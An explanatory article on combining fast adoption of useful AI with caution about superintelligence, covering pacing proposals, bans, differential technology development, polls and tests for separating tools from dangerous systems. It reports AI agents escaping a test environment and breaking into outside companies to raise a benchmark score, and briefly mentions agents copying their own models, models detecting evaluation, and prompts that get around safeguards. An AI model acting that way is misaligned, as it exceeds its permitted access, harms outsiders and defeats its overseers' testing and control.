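# Fast adoption of beneficial AI combined with caution about superhuman systems

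## What it means to favour both fast adoption and caution

People who favour both fast adoption of beneficial AI and caution about superhuman systems want clinics, schools, firms and public bodies to quickly adopt AI tools that already work. They also want developers to slow, limit or stop work on AI that would outperform people at nearly everything.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, holds a strict version. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, contrasts the tools many people want for science and medicine with the companies' race toward AI "designed to replace people". Milder versions exist inside the industry. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards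 required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Kinds of system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Its examples include ranking search results and playing chess, and software that only reads mammograms is also narrow AI. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

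The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is less firm than the definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, like predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. A developer can also fine-tune a general-purpose model by training it further on a large collection of radiological images, and a clinic can then use the result as if it were a narrow tool.

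AI systems also differ in how much they do on their own. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. Both may use the same model. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the means to run programs, and that lets it plan and try again. Agents carry more risk because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. How much more depends on where the agent runs and what it is allowed to access. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources or copy its own model elsewhere, which a customer service chatbot could not do.

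Support for fast adoption is mostly about deployment, which means putting a finished AI system to use, while the caution is mostly about the expensive stages of development before it. To develop a large model, developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while it learns general patterns from the data. After that, they refine it for particular uses and connect it to an interface, filters and other software.

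AI companies also use AI internally, including to build better AI. If AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement. It has partly begun. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hands a growing share of its development work to AI agents, though no AI has yet developed its own successor unaided. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes this speeding-up of research as a potential runaway loop. One response is to separate adoption from self-improvement by how companies use their chips. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang, Meta's AI chief, recounts that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called on all AI companies to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people and customers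 and not on recursive self-improvement. Under that proposal, the same model could fall into either category, depending on the work its owner gives it.

### Superintelligence and the harms people fear

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they don't meet this definition because they excel at only one task. Artificial general intelligence is a lower bar, requiring AI to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for whether a system is superintelligent.

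Nobody has built a superhuman system yet, and experts disagree about how far off one is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Two months later a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for 167 years, and Croxton reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The proof makes Mitchell's claim harder to defend, though it does not show that AI is better than humans at essentially all tasks.

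Three feared harms recur in the debate:

- Loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons.
- Concentration of power: the few people who command the most capable systems gain power over everyone else.

The evidence for misuse is stronger than the evidence for loss of control. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas the case for loss of control rests more on theory and laboratory tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of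 the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours under realistic conditions. Conclusive evidence about those behaviours may therefore never arrive, so the case for caution has to rest on weaker evidence.

### Why the halves are compatible, and how they still conflict

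This position favours quickly adopting existing AI systems that are beneficial, while being cautious about building superhuman systems, which do not yet exist. A person can hold both views without contradiction, just as a country can run its existing power stations at full capacity and decline to build a new type of reactor.

The precautionary principle tells regulators to guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete, while the innovation principle tells them to consider how much innovation a rule would prevent. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a Lancaster University working paper, examines whether the two are incompatible as guides for governing AI. They can conflict when applied to the same decision about the same system. The two-part position avoids this by applying the innovation principle to beneficial AI and the precautionary principle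 to superhuman systems. That works as long as the two sets of systems stay separate, which they fail to do in at least three ways.

**The same model may be both beneficial and dangerous.** An ability that helps a programmer write working code also helps a criminal write malware, and a model that summarises scientific papers for a doctor could summarise them for someone planning an attack. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 article in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful technologies are so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would reliably stop the harmful ones. If he was right about AI, caution about superhuman systems would require giving up much of the fast adoption of beneficial AI. His claim is too strong as a general rule, as the history of the ozone layer shows below, but it fits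 frontier models much better than it fits most technologies.

Delay can lead to preventable deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening program would prevent 200 deaths a year. If a regulator takes three extra years to approve it, 600 people die whom earlier use would have saved. People who favour fast adoption often make this argument, but it also applies to the caution half of the position. If more capable AI would find treatments sooner, some patients will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. A supporter of the position has to count both groups. The supporter can reply that the two possible mistakes differ in kind, because a clinic can withdraw a bad screening program but nobody can reverse human extinction. This reply supports a pause only to the extent that the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe.

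**A rule meant for one half of this position may also affect the other.** Product rules, such as medical device law, regulate an AI system according to the use its maker sells it for. Frontier rules regulate the most capable models by their capability or scale, whatever their use. A frontier rule can therefore block a model that a hospital's software depends on, and a product rule that speeds up approval for medical AI can let through a frontier agent that its maker sells as a clinical assistant. Limits on computing power raise a similar problem. Pre-training needs so much computing power that restricting access to chips can greatly slow development, which serves the aim of caution, but deployment needs chips too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer each time someone uses them.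 A cap on training alone would miss part of that progress, but extending the cap to all computing would also restrict the AI that clinics use.

### Differential technology development

The idea of speeding up some technologies while delaying others comes in its present form from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, starts from the premise that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, its development probably can't be prevented. But societies can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore argues that they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons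 for as long as possible.

Bostrom's paper puts superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, which may surprise readers who know the idea from current debates about AI. He writes that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but that humanity will have to face those at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The principle alone therefore doesn't determine whether to hasten or delay superintelligence.

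The physicist Michael Nielsen builds on this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) to object more generally that it can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, and suggests that the change may simply reflect which danger people are talking about. Similarly, a missile shield looks defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Nielsen grants that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft plainly reduce risk, but the principle is meant for new technologies and long-run effects, which are harder to judge. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, since a door lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. That supports caution about superintelligence, but Nielsen also finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence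 to develop the protective technologies, which would be an argument against caution.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restate the idea for people who fund and regulate research. They name three kinds of technology to bring forward. Defensive technologies reduce the risk from another technology without changing it, as a vaccine does. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Substitutes deliver similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy does. Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach depends on being able to foresee or identify a technology's effects and to change its timing relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible and present the approach as one consideration among several, not a replacement for broader oversight of innovation.

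Restriction and progress helped each other in the protection of the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were industrial chemicals that destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, and in 1987 high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, which gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles about them by 500%, relative to the comparison group. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to the London School of Economics' summary of the paper.

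This may not carry over well to AI. Regulators could name the harmful molecules, and refrigerators work with substitutes. There is no comparable list of AI systems to hold back, and a set of narrow tools may or may not be able to replace a general-purpose model. Enforcement may also differ. Bostrom cites ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where imperfect enforcement may be good enough, unlike technologies where a single breach could be fatal. People who fear loss of control tend to put superintelligence in the second group.

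### An example

AI has already helped read mammograms in a large Swedish trial. A nurse in a breast-screening clinic could want every clinic in the country to use AI this way and also want nobody to build superintelligence. The nurse can easily hold both views as long as the clinic's software only reads mammograms.

The supplier then offers a new version that finds more cancers. It runs on a general-purpose model that a frontier developer trained and the supplier fine-tuned. The developer is now using income from customers like this one to train a larger model. Does the nurse still want the software in every clinic? If so, does the nurse object to the current model, to its use as an agent, or only to the larger model? If halting the larger model's training also stopped the screening software from improving, how many late diagnoses would the nurse accept, and for how many years, to reduce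 the chance of a catastrophe by a given amount? Would the nurse vote for a law against superintelligence if the only workable version also delayed the clinic's software by a year? The Future of Life Institute would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The nurse would have to decide whether that is the right test and who should judge whether it has been met.

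## Versions of the position and who holds them

Supporters of this position disagree about what caution requires. Some would ban superintelligence by law, while others would only slow the companies closest to building it. Others would let those companies keep their pace but change what they use their chips for, and still others would put most of the effort into defences.

### Keep the tools and prohibit superintelligence

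On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence in which the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In a short preamble, the institute grants that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, then lists people's fears about superintelligence, which range from losing their economic role to human extinction.

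The sentence contains no demand for faster adoption. That half of the position comes from individual signatories. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants developers to build disease-curing tools rapidly, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more safely and reliably than superintelligence. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

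The signatories seem to differ on whether the ban should ever end. Moore and Harari both call superintelligence completely unnecessary. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, instead writes of advancing toward it safely once researchers know how to design systems that can't harm people. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the proposal as a safety requirement for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He says it isn't a ban in the usual sense.

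Critics can reply that developers may never be able to meet the conditions. Scientists would have to agree about the safety of a system that nobody has built, and the public would have to agree as well. If the conditions can't be met, the ban would be permanent, and any patients whom only superintelligence could have cured would go uncured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that refusing to build powerful AI may leave it to authoritarian states. Russell's framing answers the first point, since a safety test is meant to block dangerous products. It answers Amodei's only if the ban covers every country able to build such a system.

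### Pace the frontier and keep deploying

Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Company leaders took up the idea after an incident at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face, one of the victims, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its model training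 in response.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

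The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that 1,224 employees had signed the letter by the next day. In an early count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though many of the most senior employees had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

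People who want very different things signed this modest request. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, looks forward to many artificial superintelligences and promised to resist a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but not that they agree about what to do.

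Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the letter progress but far too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help much once AI began improving itself in earnest. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger should be described more plainly, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a call to "stop".

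In September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

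His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, close to what an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Amodei compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
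3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because researchers had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see how things go wrong in current models, so he believes even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on when it happens and how researchers use it. If a year of slower development produced no better methods, his argument for a second year would be weaker.

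The case for fast adoption in this version rests partly on how much value companies have yet to get from existing models. At a conference in September, Amodei said companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This was a rough guess by someone who sells the technology. If it is roughly right, adoption could continue for a long time while frontier models improved slowly. Mowshowitz likewise advises governments to design pacing so that it doesn't hinder the spread of existing AI, driverless cars or drug discovery.

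Some people who share Amodei's fears think his remedy is too weak. Eli Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy plans. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead over China allows. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China serious interest in a deal. They would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. The two sides mostly disagree about how hard it is to align superintelligent AI, which nobody can yet measure.

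### Shift effort from self-improvement to use

Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown but accepts some forms of caution. In a post on September 15, 2026, he argued that companies already have a strong reason to make their models safe, because customers won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. He added that companies face legal liability and that each can slow down on its own when necessary. He said Meta had done this when it delayed its Muse agent by several months. According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), his post also contained the proposal described earlier, that companies spend most of their computing power on serving people. Wang, Meta's AI chief, called racing toward recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest paths to losing control, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On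 Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

Zuckerberg's caution does not extend to superintelligence itself, which he promises to give away and the Future of Life Institute would forbid. In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years and wants companies to distribute it so widely that no one can dominate everyone else. He treats this balance of power as the foundation of safety.

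Market pressure may well make AI products more reliable, but it would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a company's internal tests and harmed outsiders who had not bought anything. Customers may also be happy with an agent that obeys them when they ask it to harm someone else. Ellen Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that even if anyone can use a model, a few companies own the computers it runs on. Four companies other than Meta reportedly hold more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Giving everyone an agent therefore does not by itself create a balance of power.

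Joel Thayer, a policy adviser at the America First Policy Institute, turns Zuckerberg's suggestion into a plan for medicine. In Townhall, he proposes that each frontier developer promise to devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. Compliance would be checked by the outside evaluators whom companies have already agreed to admit under an accord reached at the White House. He would also direct the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science, toward curing cancer before the end of Trump's term. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to the program.

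Thayer's plan gives companies something useful to do while they hold back, but its cancer deadline is a weakness. He notes that Presidents Nixon and Biden launched campaigns against cancer that did not deliver, and argues that this time is different because computation, not ideas, may now limit discovery. Even if that is true of discovery, a new drug still has to go through trials in patients. The 75% rule also lets a large company spend a quarter of its chips on self-improvement, and as its supply grows, that quarter could in a few years exceed its entire supply today.

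### Accelerate defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave differential technology development a more political form in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called this version "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. The name is a response to "effective accelerationism", a movement whose followers want nearly all technology to advance as fast as possible.

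Buterin argues that societies are both safer and freer when defence is easier than attack, because people then don't have to hand power to a central authority in exchange for protection. He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtering and rapid tests against pandemics, software with mathematically provable security, and systems that let internet users with opposing views correct false claims together. AI could help with all of these. He distrusts plans in which one company or government builds superintelligence first and guards it for everyone else, because that company or government could itself become a threat.

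Defences take time to build, however, and a sufficiently capable AI might get past them. Buterin accepted part of this objection in a follow-up essay in January 2025. If very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, he wrote, people would have to slow dangerous technologies as well as accelerate good ones. He would begin by making users, companies and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available industrial-scale computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist, but this measure is harsher than anything in Amodei's three steps. It would also affect hospitals whose software runs in large data centres.

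### People who reject the combination

**Speed on both counts.** Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says companies should pause when their own products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. This approach works for faults that a company can find and fix before they do much harm, but people who fear superintelligence worry about a fault that nobody gets a second chance to fix.

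President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the investor Marc Andreessen argue for speed mainly by citing competition with China. Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. On that view, caution about superhuman systems is reckless because slowing frontier development increases the main danger.

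The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take decades to adapt to a new technology. They consider worry about superintelligence misguided and expect people to stay in control. They think drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands, and favor making society more resilient instead.

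The pair doubted that AI could far exceed people at many real-world tasks, but events in 2026 have weakened that part of their argument. Thayer notes in Townhall that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Their claim about slow adoption has held up better, and Amodei's guess that companies get only 5–10% of the value they could from AI supports it. But slow adoption by hospitals and offices is little reassurance about an AI company that automates its own research, since it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adapt.

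**Caution about today's AI too.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, according to Common Dreams. The bill is broader than the Future of Life Institute's ban but still concerns development. Other people object to deployment itself. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to driverless trucks that run day and night. A rule against superintelligence would not help him, because a driverless truck that works perfectly could still take his job. Supporters of fast adoption can point to the lives or money that such tools save, but the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose their jobs.

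### Objections to pacing

Amodei's proposal quickly won support from Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, though they disagree on how to carry it out. Opponents raised three main objections.

Trump wrote that only China is happy about talk of AI endangering humanity, as WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the more dangerous systems may still be built, under a government Americans trust less. Amodei accepts this premise and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so they should keep it as large as possible.

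A slowdown may also shrink the American lead less than it first appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models, for example by training their own models on the answers. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their rivals would lose roughly six months of fresh material. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates support a slowdown of some months. Lifland and colleagues put negotiation first because they want a slowdown of many years, which the estimates don't support.

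Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that measurements will settle the matter. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A country that always needs a larger lead before it slows down will never slow down. Amodei's plan has a second difficulty, because he wants to hold China back and later reach an agreement with it. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts already describe pacing as a way to contain their country. Susan Rice instead proposes starting with a negotiated freeze, in which both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that people stay in control.

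Others suspect that the companies are acting in bad faith. Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering large stock market listings when the debate began, and warnings about how powerful a product is can work as advertising. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto replies that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about, and that needing to please investors doesn't prove him insincere. Arguments against regulation can also be self-interested. Transformer describes how technology companies have used the supposed race with China to argue for lighter regulation. Outside evaluation is more useful than guessing at motives, because evaluators can check whether a company does what it promised.

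The third objection, that pacing protects the companies already in front, has more force. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued in a National Public Radio article that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a privately coordinated slowdown. In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result.

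A freeze would preserve Bellamy's six-month gap, but a limit that applied only to the most capable models would let his institute catch up. Amodei lends the critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A government rule would be easier to defend than a private agreement among the market leaders, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support.

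### Opinion polls

Americans mostly want AI to develop more slowly, but their answers vary with the question. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered when the superintelligence statement came out. Several polling organisations asked about the pace of AI after Amodei's essay. The table takes their figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the survey on the Sanders–Casar bill. It paraphrases the questions.

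| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| Public First for Politico (The Blaze) | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
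| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days ending September 20, 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published October 8, 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence? | 68% support |

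The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policy it asked about, so its result deserves some caution. Its president, Max Tegmark, also overstated another finding from the survey. Only 5% of respondents supported the current, unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the 95% includes everyone who didn't choose the status quo, whatever they thought about superintelligence. In the fuller results, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

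Polls by organisations without a stake in the ban show similar results, though Public First, Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in general, not superintelligence. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

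Support for fast adoption is less clear. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, found that a majority preferred measures aimed at deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or no regulation.

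CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest to showing whether the same people hold both views. It reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults, conducted on September 16–18 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common answer was to slow it down. But two majorities in one sample don't have to consist of the same people. If, for example, 60% gave each answer, the overlap could be anything from 20% to 60%.

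The same arithmetic gives a minimum for AP-NORC's poll. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, so at least about three in ten must have said both. However, innovation is a vaguer goal than putting AI into clinics, and someone can expect AI to cure diseases without wanting their own hospital to adopt it quickly. A pollster could measure support for the two-part position directly by asking the same people whether clinics should adopt proven AI tools faster and whether the law should forbid superintelligence, and counting those who said yes to both.

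## Drawing the line between useful tools and systems to hold back

A pollster who asks about "proven AI tools" and "superintelligence" leaves each respondent to decide which systems belong in which group. A regulator would need a test that works on real products, many of which fall between the two. People who favour caution have proposed at least four tests, based on a system's combination of abilities, whether its developer can show that people control it, the computing power used to train it, and how well the underlying model predicts text.

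### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sorts AI by three properties in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. Autonomy is how far a system acts on its own, generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them.

Systems with only one of the three properties worry him least. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do nothing else. A small language model is general, but it is neither independent nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at the board game Go, where it beat the best human players. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He would forbid systems that fully combine all three.

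Under this test, developers could still build many kinds of systems, including "oracles" that answer questions in many fields but take no action, superhuman systems for scientific prediction, and general systems that stay at human level. They could even combine several AI components with ordinary software into a general and highly capable system, as long as people could follow and control how the parts worked together.

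Aguirre backs up the test with limits on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

All three properties come in degrees, but Aguirre gives no scale that shows where "general" begins. A protein model like AlphaFold 3 looks like one of his narrow scientific tools, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose. Autonomy is even harder to determine, because a customer who buys an oracle can add scaffolding that turns it into an agent.

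The test may also cover systems that already exist. In early 2025, Aguirre wrote that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on general-purpose models, acted without instructions and were skilled at hacking. A strict regulator could say that they already had all three properties. Caution would then require withdrawing existing systems, a much bigger demand than not building new ones.

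### Showing that people are in control

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, draws the line by outcome. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Developers would have to show that a system met safety standards before selling it, much as drug companies must with a new medicine. Autonomy and generality would matter only to the extent that they made control harder to demonstrate.

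Aguirre, who also wants guaranteed control, asks developers to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do.

Showing that a system rarely fails is very demanding through testing alone. If a system completes *n* independent test tasks without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tasks without a failure. Even then, the figure would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the system behaved the same way in both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that coming models will become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which would undermine the second assumption.

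Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others therefore hope to replace some testing with mathematical proof. A developer would write a program and prove that it has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can do this today for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI will make much longer proofs possible, but he calls the plan very ambitious.

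One objection is that Tegmark's definition departs from ordinary usage. People usually contrast tools with agents, so a map application that suggests a route is a tool but a driverless car is not. Under Tegmark's definition, the car can be a tool, while a chatbot that never acts might not be one because nobody can guarantee what it will write.

The definition of "tool" matters in practice. If it means "controllable", the claim that tools are safe is close to true by definition, and it doesn't tell a hospital which products it may keep. Someone who agrees to "keep the tools" may be picturing today's chatbots, which a strict standard could exclude. It is still relatively easy to write prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

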